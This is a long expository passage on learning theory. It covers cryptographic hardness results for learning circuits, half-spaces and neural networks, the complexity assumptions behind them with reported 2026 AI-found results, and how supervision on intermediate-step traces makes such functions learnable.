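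The proof that f is pseudorandom uses the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption. It states that, given g, g^a and g^b for random a and b, no fast algorithm can tell g^(ab) from g^c for a random c. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) states that the same assumption makes threshold circuits of depth 4 hard to learn. Naor and Reingold also gave a version based on factoring. *Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Monotone Functions* (Dachman-Soled, Lee and colleagues, 2009) notes that this makes depth-5 circuits hard to learn on uniformly random inputs, even with membership queries.

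The total work can also be small. *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions* (2021) proves that if pseudorandom functions exist, some of them need only about 2n two-input gates for n input bits. A circuit needs n − 1 such gates just to connect every input bit to the answer.

The length of the computation does affect how much a theorist has to assume to prove that learning is hard. For circuits of polynomial size, it is enough to assume that any one-way function exists. For shallow circuits, the proofs rely on particular problems, such as RSA or DDH, whose structure allows a quick parallel computation. Kearns and Valiant point out that the general assumption implies only that some class of polynomial-size circuits is hard to learn, and implies nothing about simpler classes.

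### Two layers are enough

Threshold circuits of depth 2 with small weights cannot compute pseudorandom functions, so proving that they are hard to learn requires another method. Klivans and Sherstov give one in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*. A half-space is a function that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. An intersection of half-spaces outputs 1 when all of the half-spaces do, so it is a layer of threshold gates followed by a single AND gate.

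Their proof uses a cipher by the computer scientist Oded Regev. The public key is a list of large numbers. The sender encrypts a 0 by adding up a random subset of the list modulo a fixed number N, and encrypts a 1 by also adding half of one particular number on the list. The receiver multiplies the ciphertext W by a secret number A, and reads a 0 if the result lies within 1/4 of a whole number and a 1 otherwise. As with RSA, anyone with the public key can produce labelled examples.

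This decryption fits into two layers. Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be the binary digits of W, starting from the lowest. Then A·W is the sum of the terms A·2^j for which wⱼ = 1. Only the distance from A·W to the nearest whole number matters, so the receiver can replace each A·2^j with its fractional part cⱼ and compute S = c₀w₀ + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …. With three digits, S lies between 0 and 3, and the message is 0 exactly when S is outside the intervals 0.25 to 0.75, 1.25 to 1.75, and 2.25 to 2.75.

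S lies outside the first interval when (S − 0.25)(S − 0.75) > 0. Expanding this expression gives terms that are products of two input bits. If the input already includes those products as extra bits, the condition compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which makes it a half-space. The other intervals work the same way. As in the RSA problem, the input contains the results of a step that anyone could carry out, so only the part that depends on the secret remains to be computed.

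Klivans and Sherstov concluded that if certain lattice problems are hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm, proper or improper, learns intersections of n^ε half-spaces in n dimensions, for any constant ε > 0. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find its shortest nonzero vector.

Later papers proved hardness for fewer half-spaces. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, showed that learning is hard for any number of half-spaces that grows with n, however slowly. They proved the same for the number of terms in a DNF formula, although a fast algorithm exists for any constant number of terms. Both results rest on a less standard assumption, that there are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning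 Intersections of Halfspaces*, returned to lattice problems and proved hardness for any number of half-spaces that grows faster than log log N in N dimensions (log₂ log₂ N is about 4.3 when N is a million).

Linear programming learns a single half-space in polynomial time. Tiegel reports that for two half-spaces with arbitrary inputs, nobody has found either a polynomial-time algorithm or evidence that improper learning is hard.

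### Shallow circuits that are easier to learn

Some circuits of constant depth are much easier to learn. The class AC⁰ contains the functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute, when each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Linial, Mansour and Nisan found an algorithm that learns AC⁰ from uniformly random examples in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n^((log n)^c) for some constant c. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time.

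Servedio describes how it works. Write each bit as 1 or −1, so that a parity function is a product of some of the bits. Every function is a weighted sum of such products. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The squares of the weights always add up to 1, and here the single-bit terms account for three quarters of the total. If the learner drops the last term and takes the sign of the rest, it gets the majority right on every input.

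The weight of a product is the average of the label times that product over all inputs, so the learner can estimate it from random examples. The learner estimates the weight of every product of at most d bits. To predict the label of a new input, it multiplies each product by its estimated weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. With 1,000 input bits and d = 3, there are about 167 million weights to estimate. The method works if the products of more than d bits contribute little to the target.

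For AC⁰ circuits, products of many input bits contribute little. In a DNF formula, for example, a random input satisfies an AND of more than 20 literals with probability below one in a million. If the formula has 1,000 terms, the learner can therefore ignore all terms of that length and be wrong on less than 0.1% of inputs. Each remaining term depends on at most 20 bits. For AC⁰ circuits of depth k and size s in general, the current bound, from *Learning AC^0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (2026), is that products of up to about (log s)^(k−1) · log(1/ε) bits are enough for error ε. *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models* (2024) extends the algorithm to samples in which an adversary has corrupted a fraction η of the examples, with essentially the same running time and an error of at most 2η + ε.

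Even AC⁰ probably can't be learned in polynomial time on uniform inputs. Dachman-Soled and colleagues cite a result by Kharitonov that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this if factoring takes time 2^(n^ε) for some ε > 0. Threshold gates make the problem harder. Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram proved in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) that not even a quasi-polynomial algorithm learns constant-depth threshold circuits on uniform inputs, if a standard lattice problem has no quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm. Both classes have constant depth, so the difference comes from the gates. A threshold gate can combine small contributions from all its inputs, while a large AND gate gives the same answer on almost every random input.

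Parity gates are an intermediate case. Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025) note that AC⁰ circuits with added parity gates cannot compute pseudorandom functions of subexponential security, because an attacker with quasi-polynomially many samples can distinguish the functions these circuits compute from random ones. They propose a candidate pseudorandom function that might be secure against attackers who see fewer samples.

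### Long computations that are easy to learn

Suppose a program applies a fixed scrambling rule to its input a million times and outputs one bit of the result. If the learner knows the rule, the concept class contains only one function, and the learner needs no examples because it can run the program itself.

Now suppose the rule depends on 20 unknown bits, which have about a million possible settings. By the finite-class bound, about 1,850 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. If a wrong setting matches each label about half the time, the learner needs two runs on average to reject it. Testing every setting then takes about two million runs of a million steps each, or about 35 minutes at a billion steps per second. Doubling the length of the computation raises the time to 70 minutes, while doubling the number of unknown bits to 40 raises it to about 70 years.

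Joshi and colleagues prove a more general version of the point about examples for next-token generators, which are rules that map a sequence to its next symbol. The same generator runs for T steps, adding a symbol each time, and the last symbol is the answer. Each generator therefore yields just one function from inputs to answers, so a finite class F of generators yields at most |F| functions, whatever T is. The finite-class bound on the number of examples then applies again, up to a factor of 2, and it does not depend on T.

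A class of long computations can be hard to learn. The class of all polynomial-size circuits is one example, but it contains the shallow circuits above, so it would be hard to learn even if every long computation in it were easy to learn.

### Unknowns that cannot be checked one at a time

Learning is hard when the target has many unknown parameters and the computation mixes them so thoroughly that the learner cannot check any part of a guess separately. This explains these cases better than the length of the computation does, but it is an interpretation of the results and not a theorem.

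A learner needs far fewer trials if it can check parts of its guess separately. Suppose that 100 unknown bits are divided into ten blocks of ten. If the learner can test each block on its own, it needs at most 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 trials. If it can test only complete guesses, it may need 2^100, or about 10^30. A function that is hard to learn therefore cannot allow quick tests of separate parts.

The easy classes have such tests. When Valiant's algorithm learns a conjunction, one positive example can rule out a literal, whatever the other literals are. The algorithm for AC⁰ estimates each weight from a separate average.

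In Regev's cipher, all the secret fractions go into a single sum, and the label shows only whether that sum is near a whole number. Naor and Reingold's function multiplies together about half of its secret numbers on a typical input. A learner that chooses its inputs can isolate one of these numbers, a₁, because f(000…0) = h and f(100…0) = h^(a₁). But a₁ may have hundreds of digits, and under the DDH assumption the learner has no fast way to recover those digits from the two values, either all at once or a few at a time.

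The same idea explains why only some intermediate values help. The squares in the RSA problem come from the ciphertext, so the learner cannot use them to test a guess about the secret exponent. Blum's modified version of the tree reveals strings that come from the secret key, and a simple algorithm learns that version.

Parity functions show that mixing the unknowns does not always make learning hard. On random inputs, a guess that is wrong about one bit of the hidden subset fits the labels no better than any other wrong guess, yet Gaussian elimination finds the subset quickly. Mixing makes learning hard only if no such shortcut exists, and researchers assume but have not proved that none exists for the cryptographic functions.

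### What a network can compute and what it can learn

Length does matter for whether a neural network can compute a function at all, which is easy to confuse with whether it can learn the function. Some weights may let the network compute the function even though training fails to find them.

The simplest example of the first problem is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Malach notes that linear predictors can be learned efficiently in many settings but cannot compute XOR. Suppose a linear predictor outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it must output 0 on 00, so θ is at least 0. It must output 1 on 10 and 01, so w₁ and w₂ both exceed θ. Then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the predictor wrongly outputs 1 on 11, regardless of the number of examples or the training time.

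Depth imposes a similar limit on larger networks. In a single pass, a network with a fixed number of layers carries out a fixed number of parallel steps, so it can't compute a function that needs a longer chain of steps. Arunachalam and colleagues point out that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute everything that such a network computes, if its size and weights are at most polynomial.

The hardness theorems concern the second problem. Joshi and colleagues note that networks of polynomial size, like circuits, can compute any function that takes polynomial time. But we lack a polynomial-time method of finding suitable weights from examples. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) studies target networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs follow a standard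 Gaussian distribution, and the labels contain a small amount of noise. A small, shallow network can compute each target, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these targets from examples if a standard lattice problem is hard.

Adding layers can let a network compute more functions, but the hardness theorems for improper learning still apply, because they already allow the learner to output a deeper network.

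A predictor can also compute more functions if it writes down an intermediate result. For example, a linear predictor can first write z = 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and z = 0 otherwise. It can then compute XOR by testing whether x₁ + x₂ − 2z > 0.5. This shows that suitable weights exist for both steps, but not that a learner can find them from examples that leave out z.

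## How firm are the assumptions behind the hardness results?

Every theorem showing that improper learning is hard assumes that some other problem is hard, and nobody has proved that any of those problems is. An unconditional proof that no fast algorithm learns polynomial-size circuits would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could learn them.

### What happens if P equals NP

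Suppose an unknown circuit with 100 input bits and 1,000 gates has labelled a sample. Describing each gate takes about 24 bits: 2 for its type and 11 for each of its two inputs, which may come from input bits or other gates. The whole description takes about 24,000 bits.

A learner can ask whether some circuit of this size fits the sample and has a description that starts with 0. This question is in NP because anyone given such a circuit can quickly check it by running it on every example. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could answer the question. The learner would use the answer to fix the first bit, ask the same about the second, and have a complete circuit after about 24,000 questions. By the finite-class bound, a circuit of this size that fits 1.7 million examples has an error of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. A learner that does not know the number of gates can try 1,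 2, 4 and so on.

Learning can be hard only if P ≠ NP, and the known hardness proofs assume more than that. Servedio distinguishes the worst-case assumptions that are enough for results on proper learning from the stronger average-case assumptions behind results on improper learning. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instances. It is hard on average if fast algorithms fail on typical instances from a distribution that anyone can sample. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because a randomly chosen key has to be secure.

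Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for secure cryptography, and refers to five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In one, P ≠ NP but nobody can find the hard instances efficiently. In another, anyone can generate hard instances, but not together with their solutions, so one-way functions do not exist. The cryptographic hardness proofs would not work in either world.

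### The assumptions in use

The table lists the main assumptions, each of which states that no polynomial-time algorithm can do a certain task.

| The task | What is hard to learn if the assumption holds | Could a large quantum computer do the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Invert a certain easily computed function on typical outputs (a one-way function) | Circuits of polynomial size | For some candidate functions, no known method |
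| Factor products of two large primes, or decrypt RSA | Formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | Yes |
| Tell g^(ab) from a random power of g (the DDH assumption) | Threshold circuits of depth 4 | Yes |
| Solve certain short-vector problems on lattices | Intersections of a slowly growing number of half-spaces; networks with one hidden layer and noisy labels | No known method |
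| Tell random K-SAT formulas from satisfiable ones | DNF formulas | No known method |
| Tell the output of a local pseudorandom generator from coin flips | DNF formulas with a slowly growing number of terms | No known method |

The two "yes" entries come from an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. It factors integers in polynomial time on a quantum computer and also recovers the exponent a from g^a, which is enough to break DDH.

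If someone broke RSA, Kearns and Valiant's proof would no longer establish hardness, but formulas, automata and threshold circuits would not automatically become learnable. Someone who can break RSA can learn RSA decryption functions, which are only a small part of these classes. The lattice assumption also implies that all three classes are hard to learn. An intersection of half-spaces is a shallow threshold circuit, any constant-depth threshold circuit has an equivalent formula of polynomial size, and an automaton can evaluate a formula if it reads enough copies of the input.

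The last two assumptions in the table are newer. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz introduced the approach based on random constraints in *From Average Case Complexity to Improper Learning Complexity* (2013). In a constraint satisfaction problem, the goal is to find values of n variables that satisfy a list of constraints, each on a few variables. A long list of random constraints almost certainly has no solution, but proving this for a particular list may be hard.

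In outline, their reduction turns each constraint into a labelled example, and an assignment of values to the variables acts as the hidden key. If the constraints have a solution, some function in the concept class fits all the labels, whereas random constraints produce labels that are effectively coin flips. A fast learner could therefore tell the two cases apart, as with pseudorandom functions.

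Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer disproved the original assumption in *How to Refute a Random CSP* (2015), with an algorithm that recognises many kinds of unsolvable random problem. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz later re-proved the hardness result for DNF formulas from a narrower assumption about random K-SAT, in which each constraint is an OR of K literals. The table uses this narrower assumption.

Newer assumptions often give stronger theorems. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) gives two proofs of hardness for a learning problem in which a simple rule runs for T steps before producing an answer. The first assumes that no subexponential-time quantum algorithm can solve certain lattice problems, and it requires T to grow faster than log d · log log d, where d is the problem size. The second assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist, and it requires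 only that T grow with d, however slowly.

### Why NP-hardness has not replaced them

Assuming only P ≠ NP would be better, but the graph-colouring proof for 3-term DNF formulas does not extend easily to improper learning. A reduction that ruled out improper learning would have to turn every graph without a valid colouring into a sample whose labels no quickly computable rule can predict, and every colourable graph into a sample that a small circuit fits. These two kinds of sample closely resemble the random and pseudorandom functions of cryptography.

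Applebaum, Barak and Xiao made this difficulty precise in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008). They showed that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if someone proved improper learning NP-hard using any of several standard types of reduction, including the kind that turns each instance into a single learning problem. The hierarchy is a sequence of larger and larger classes built on top of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it never stops growing.

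Their theorem does not rule out adaptive reductions, which use the learner's earlier answers to choose later problems. However, they showed that a reduction with a constant number of such rounds would give a way to turn any problem in NP that is hard on average into a one-way function. That would solve a major open problem by ruling out the second of the two worlds above.

Hirahara came closer in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). He proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, under randomised reductions, when the learner's program may be only slightly longer than the shortest one that works. This lies between proper and improper learning, because the learner may use any kind of program, but only up to a certain length. The permitted factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of the input length, whereas a result on improper learning would have to allow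 every polynomial factor. Hirahara also observed that proving the result for a modestly larger factor would show that if NP has problems that are hard in the worst case, it also has problems that are hard on average.

In *NP-Hardness of Approximating Meta-Complexity* (2023), Huang, Ilango and Ren obtained a nearly optimal hardness factor for a related problem, estimating the length of the shortest fast program that turns one given string into another. Their proof still relies on cryptography, because it assumes that a powerful form of encryption exists.

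### AI results from late 2026

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any input satisfies a given 3-CNF formula. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm that also counts the satisfying inputs. OpenAI's algorithm does the same for k-CNF formulas with any fixed k. According to Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the exponent in the OpenAI algorithm's running time grows like n · log log n / √(log n).

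These algorithms bear on the last two assumptions in the table. Random K-SAT and finding the seed of a local generator are both special cases of the problem they solve, the second because each output bit is a constraint on a few bits of the seed. Both tasks can therefore be solved in less than exponential time. The hardness theorems are unaffected because they assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the new running times are far above polynomial.

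The result also has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Computational Complexity points out that the algorithm also doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating other problems into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

In November, AI models at the same companies proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of a matrix. He regards this as a step towards proving P ≠ NP, but even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish any of the assumptions in the table.

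At the end of November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices with results found by an internal model. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one of them describes a quantum attack on two new cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack gives ordinary computers no new way to break lattice ciphers and quantum computers no advantage against less structured lattices. The learning theorems use general lattices, which lack the extra structure of the new standards, so the attack does not affect them. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

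The assumptions that factoring, RSA and Diffie–Hellman are hard to break are less certain. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing the two companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement excludes the American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Those standards mainly replace RSA and Diffie–Hellman-type systems, so these older systems are the most likely to be affected. But *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (CircleID) notes that the affected algorithms remain undisclosed, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

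A weakness of this kind could be serious for users and still leave the learning theorems intact. Only a polynomial-time attack would contradict the assumptions, but an attack doesn't have to run in polynomial time to make today's key lengths unsafe. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that "cracked" is the wrong word for what happened, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. As of early December 2026, no public result refutes any assumption in the table for ordinary computers.

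### Worst cases and typical cases

Even if all the assumptions are true, the theorems do not show that a particular natural task, such as recognising faces, is hard to learn from data such as labelled photographs. They are about classes of functions, and a class consisting of a single quickly computable function is always easy to learn. A class is hard to learn if every fast algorithm fails on at least one target function and one input distribution, which may differ from one algorithm to the next.

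Typical members of a class can also be much easier to learn than the worst ones. No known algorithm learns all decision trees with polynomially many leaves in polynomial time from random examples, even when the inputs are uniformly random. But Jackson and Servedio's *Learning Random Log-Depth Decision Trees under the Uniform Distribution* (2005) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that learns almost all such trees when the trees are generated at random. Something similar may be true of neural networks. Joshi and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not efficiently learnable in the worst case, but that researchers believe predicting the next symbol is easy in practice when the traces are rich and consistent enough.

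But some of the hardness does apply to typical targets and ordinary inputs. The pseudorandom functions of Goldreich and colleagues have random keys, and the theorem holds for uniformly random inputs. The proof still works if a fast algorithm learns these functions to 99% accuracy for only 1% of the keys, as long as the tester checks the hypothesis on 100 fresh inputs instead of one. The chance of at least 90 correct answers is about 1% if the function is pseudorandom, compared with less than 1 in 10^16 if it is truly random. The same argument covers any fraction of keys that is at least one over a polynomial, so a fast learner fails on almost every function in the family.

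These functions are typical members of a family that cryptographers designed to be unpredictable, and natural tasks may not resemble them. But Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton showed in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993) that any family whose typical members are hard to learn would be useful in cryptography. A program can pick a random key and random inputs, then output the inputs with the labels that the key gives them. The program runs quickly, but inverting it means finding a key that fits the labels, and by the finite-class bound such a key would probably predict new labels well. So if no fast algorithm can learn the functions for typical keys, the program is hard to invert and one-way functions exist.

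## How does seeing the intermediate steps make the same functions learnable?

Seeing the intermediate steps lets a learner find the parts of a hidden function one at a time, instead of all together as it would have to with only inputs and answers. Valiant anticipated this in 1984 when he suggested building complicated concepts from simple ones. He wrote that the teacher would have to "identify, name, and sequence" the intermediate concepts as a programmer would, and that learning theory would then indicate how large each piece could be. He left this as a remark, without a protocol or a theorem.

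### Teaching a concept one part at a time

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) presents an algorithm that learns any Boolean circuit in time polynomial in the circuit's size when a teacher breaks the target into sub-concepts.

Their example is a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent. It has seven yes-or-no inputs, and they write it as a program of seven lines:

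1. y₁ = I provide more than half of the person's support AND the person did not file a joint return
2. y₂ = my child OR my parent
3. y₃ = under 19 OR in college
4. y₄ = income under $1,900 AND y₂
5. y₅ = my child AND y₃
6. y₆ = y₄ OR y₅
7. y₇ = y₁ AND y₆

Each line is an AND or an OR of two items, and each item is an input or an earlier line, possibly negated. There are 168 possibilities for the first line and 624 for the seventh, which can also use the six lines before it. A learner that must find all seven lines together faces about 6 × 10^17 possible programs, while one that can test each line separately has only 2,632 candidates in total.

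The simplest way to allow separate tests is to show the values of all seven lines with every example. Rivest and Sloan called this "easy but trivial". The teacher would have to state, for every person in the sample, whether that person is a close relative, is young or in college, and so on. Rivest and Sloan wanted a teacher who helps less, so their protocol has one lesson for each line. In lesson i the learner sees random people, always drawn from the same distribution, with only the value of yᵢ for each. The teacher never returns to a line after its lesson.

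Under this protocol, the learner needs the value of y₂ in lesson 4 to work out the rule for y₄, but it has only the approximate rule it learned for y₂. If that rule gives the wrong value for someone, the correct rule for y₄ may appear to contradict that person's label, and the learner would discard it. The learner must therefore be able to tell when it is unsure of an earlier line's value.

The solution, which Sloan (1989) credits to Rivest in *Computational Learning Theory*, is to keep every rule that fits the examples instead of choosing one. Suppose no parents appeared in lesson 2. Then "my child OR my parent" and "my child AND NOT my parent" both fit, and the learner keeps both. When a parent appears in lesson 4, the two rules give different answers, so the learner skips that example. When all the remaining rules give the same answer, that answer must be right, because the true rule is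 always among them. The learner therefore studies each new line using only examples for which it is certain of the answers to all the earlier lines.

The finished program works the same way. It answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. Suppose the target has l lines with at most K candidates each. To keep "I don't know" answers rare, every lesson uses enough examples that each surviving candidate is probably wrong on at most a fraction ε/(lK) of the usable inputs. The candidates for one line then disagree on at most a fraction ε/l of those inputs, so across all l lines the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε. The number of examples is polynomial in the size of the problem because l and K are.

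The program can also identify the line that caused an "I don't know", which would let the learner ask for another lesson on that line. If a user prefers a hypothesis that always answers, the learner can pick any surviving rule for each line and join the chosen rules into a circuit. This circuit satisfies the usual PAC guarantee.

Recent theory mostly uses a protocol in which every example comes with its whole trace, the recorded sequence of steps from input to answer. Rivest and Sloan set this protocol aside, but Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute the underlying principle to them.

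### What a trace reveals about the ciphers

The toy RSA cipher shows how much a trace can reveal. To decrypt 26 with her secret exponent 7, Alice multiplies numbers from the list 26, 16 and 25, which are the first, second and fourth powers of 26 modulo 33. A learner that sees only this list and the lowest bit of the message cannot tell which powers she multiplied.

Now suppose Alice also records the running product after she considers each power in the list. The trace is 26, 20, 5. The learner can check each step separately:

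| Power on the list | Running product | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (first) | 26 | Alice used it, because the product would otherwise still be 1 |
| 16 (second) | 20 | Alice used it, because 26 × 16 leaves remainder 20 |
| 25 (fourth) | 5 | Alice used it, because 20 × 25 leaves remainder 5 |

The exponent is therefore 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. If it had been 3, the trace would have been 26, 20, 20, and the learner would have known from the repeated value that Alice skipped the fourth power. The learner can now decrypt any ciphertext. For 13, the list is 13, 4, 16, and the learner multiplies all three numbers to get 7, the correct message.

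The same method works at full size, with a modulus of 2,048 bits. The learner makes about 2,048 comparisons, one for each bit of the exponent. A comparison fails to determine its bit only if the power on the list equals 1, which almost never happens with a large modulus. So a single trace is enough to learn a function that no known fast algorithm can learn from any feasible number of labelled examples.

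This does not contradict Kearns and Valiant's theorem. In their proof, Eve makes her own training examples with the public key, but she cannot make the traces, because computing the running products requires Alice's exponent. An algorithm that learns from traces therefore doesn't help Eve unless Alice provides the traces.

The tree of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali is almost as quick to learn from traces. In the toy version with the key 01, suppose each trace lists the strings on the path to the leaf but leaves out the key. The trace for input 01 is 11, 10, and the trace for input 10 is 00, 10. The learner knows from these two examples that the root's children are 11 and 00. Anyone can run the generator G, so the learner computes G(11) = 0010 and G(00) = 1001 to get the four leaves 00, 10, 10 and 01.

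A tree with 100 levels is no harder to learn. Each trace contains one of the root's two children, so two traces whose inputs start with different bits together contain both. Eight uniformly random examples include at least one input starting with 0 and one starting with 1 with a probability above 99%. The learner never finds the key, which G still protects, but it can compute the function on every input from the two children.

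In both ciphers, the trace lets the learner test small parts of the secret separately, which the answers alone do not allow.

Attackers exploit the same effect against real devices. One common way to decrypt RSA squares a number for every bit of the secret exponent and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The multiplication takes time and power, so someone who measures how long a chip takes, or how much current it draws, can sometimes work out the exponent. Cryptographers call this a side-channel attack. These attacks don't disprove the RSA assumption, which concerns attackers who see only inputs and outputs. To prevent them, designers try to make the device's timing and power use the same for every key.

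### Learning each step as a separate problem

One or two traces are enough for these ciphers because of their particular structure. In 2023, Malach proved a general theorem. If each of the T steps in a trace follows a rule from a class that some fast algorithm can PAC learn, then a fast algorithm can learn all T rules from complete traces, and so learn to predict the final answer. The rules may differ from step to step.

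The proof treats each step as a separate learning problem. For step t, the input is x followed by the first t − 1 steps, and the label is step t. On each problem, the learner is allowed an error of at most ε/T and a failure probability of at most δ/T. The errors add up to at most ε, so the chance that any of the T rules is wrong on a random trace is at most ε. With 1,000 steps and a total error of 1%, each rule may be wrong on at most one trace in 100,000.

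During training, each rule works from the correct earlier steps, but afterwards it has to work from steps that the learned rules produced. Malach handles this mismatch by induction. On at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, every rule gives the right next step whenever the earlier steps are right. On such an input, the first rule starts from x alone, so its step is right. The second rule then starts from a correct trace, so its step is right too, and so on up to the answer. On the remaining inputs, at most a fraction ε, an early mistake can make every later step wrong.

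Malach's learner doesn't need the option of answering "I don't know", because the trace contains the earlier values that Rivest and Sloan's learner had to reconstruct.

The rule for each step can be very simple. A linear next-token predictor is a half-space applied to the symbols so far, so linear programming can learn it. Each gate in a threshold circuit is also a half-space. If the trace lists each gate's output after the outputs it depends on, every step is a half-space applied to the input and the earlier steps. So a sequence of T linear predictors can simulate any threshold circuit with T gates, and a sequence of polynomially many can compute anything that a program computes in polynomial time.

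Threshold circuits include functions that are hard to learn from inputs and answers alone, such as intersections of half-spaces. The trace of an intersection has one bit for each half-space, followed by the answer. The learner finds each half-space by solving a separate linear programme for its bit.

### Who can supply the traces

Malach summarises the result by calling next-token predictors "universal learners". Formally, for any function f that a Turing machine computes efficiently, and any distribution of inputs, there is a dataset from which a linear predictor learns to approximate f. The dataset depends on f, and in the proof it comes from a linear predictor that already simulates the Turing machine. So someone who can already compute f step by step, in a suitable format, must supply the traces.

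The existence of a helpful dataset would mean little by itself, because a dataset could encode a program for f, which Valiant designed his protocol to exclude. Malach's learnability theorem is stronger than an existence claim because the inputs are random, the same algorithm works for every target in the class, and the learner must succeed on unseen inputs. But a trace can still come close to a program, as the RSA trace does by giving the learner the secret exponent one bit per step.

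Sloan mentions two objections to extremely helpful examples. One is that learning from them is really programming, and the other is that somebody has to find a teacher who can produce them. The first matters less if the teacher can carry out a procedure but can't easily write it as a program. Someone who can't code, for example, can still produce worked examples of long multiplication. The second is harder to answer, because if nobody knows a function's steps, there are no traces to record, and the theorem gives no way to find the steps.

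Malach acknowledges that the difficulty of learning remains, and that long traces may be hard or impossible to obtain. He also writes that if some program could achieve artificial general intelligence, then training simple next-token predictors on the right data could in theory achieve it too. This follows from the theorem, but the training data in the theorem would be traces of that program, which nobody could record without first having the program.

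### One rule for every step

Malach's construction uses a new predictor at every step, so the number of unknown weights grows with the length of the trace. A language model instead uses the same weights for every symbol it generates. Joshi and colleagues built their 2025 framework around this reuse of weights, which they call time-invariance.

The target is a single next-token generator f, which extends an input x by one symbol at a time for T steps and ends with the answer. In end-to-end learning, the learner trains on x and the answer, while in trace-supervised learning it trains on x and all T symbols. Both kinds of learner are tested only on the final answer.

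The main example is the class of iterated linear thresholds. Here f looks at the last d bits of the string and writes 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold. Suppose d = 3, the weights are a, b and c from left to right, and the threshold is θ. With a = 1, b = 1, c = −1 and θ = 1, the input 110 produces the trace 1, 0, 1. A learner that sees the trace but not the weights can write down one inequality for each step:

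| Last three bits | Next bit | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | a + b ≥ θ |
| 101 | 0 | a + c < θ |
| 010 | 1 | b ≥ θ |

With m examples, the learner gets mT inequalities in d + 1 unknowns. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time. By the same induction as in Malach's proof, a generator with these weights reproduces every trace in the sample, including the final answers.

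Fitting the sample is enough because the class is not too large. The weights can be any real numbers, but many choices of weights give the same rule on strings of d bits. There are at most 2^(d²) different rules, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so the finite-class bound requires only a polynomial number of examples. By the same argument, if another class of generators has polynomial VC dimension and a fast algorithm can find a rule in it that fits any consistent set of next-symbol examples, then a fast algorithm can learn the iterated version from traces.

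Without the trace, the learner doesn't know which inequalities to solve. It knows that 110 leads to a 1 after three steps, but the two bits in between could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each possibility gives different inequalities. For 1,000 such examples there are 4^1000 combinations. Once the learner knows the right combination, it can solve the inequalities by linear programming. The number of combinations does not prove that learning is hard, since a cleverer algorithm might avoid searching through them.

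### Why answers alone are not enough

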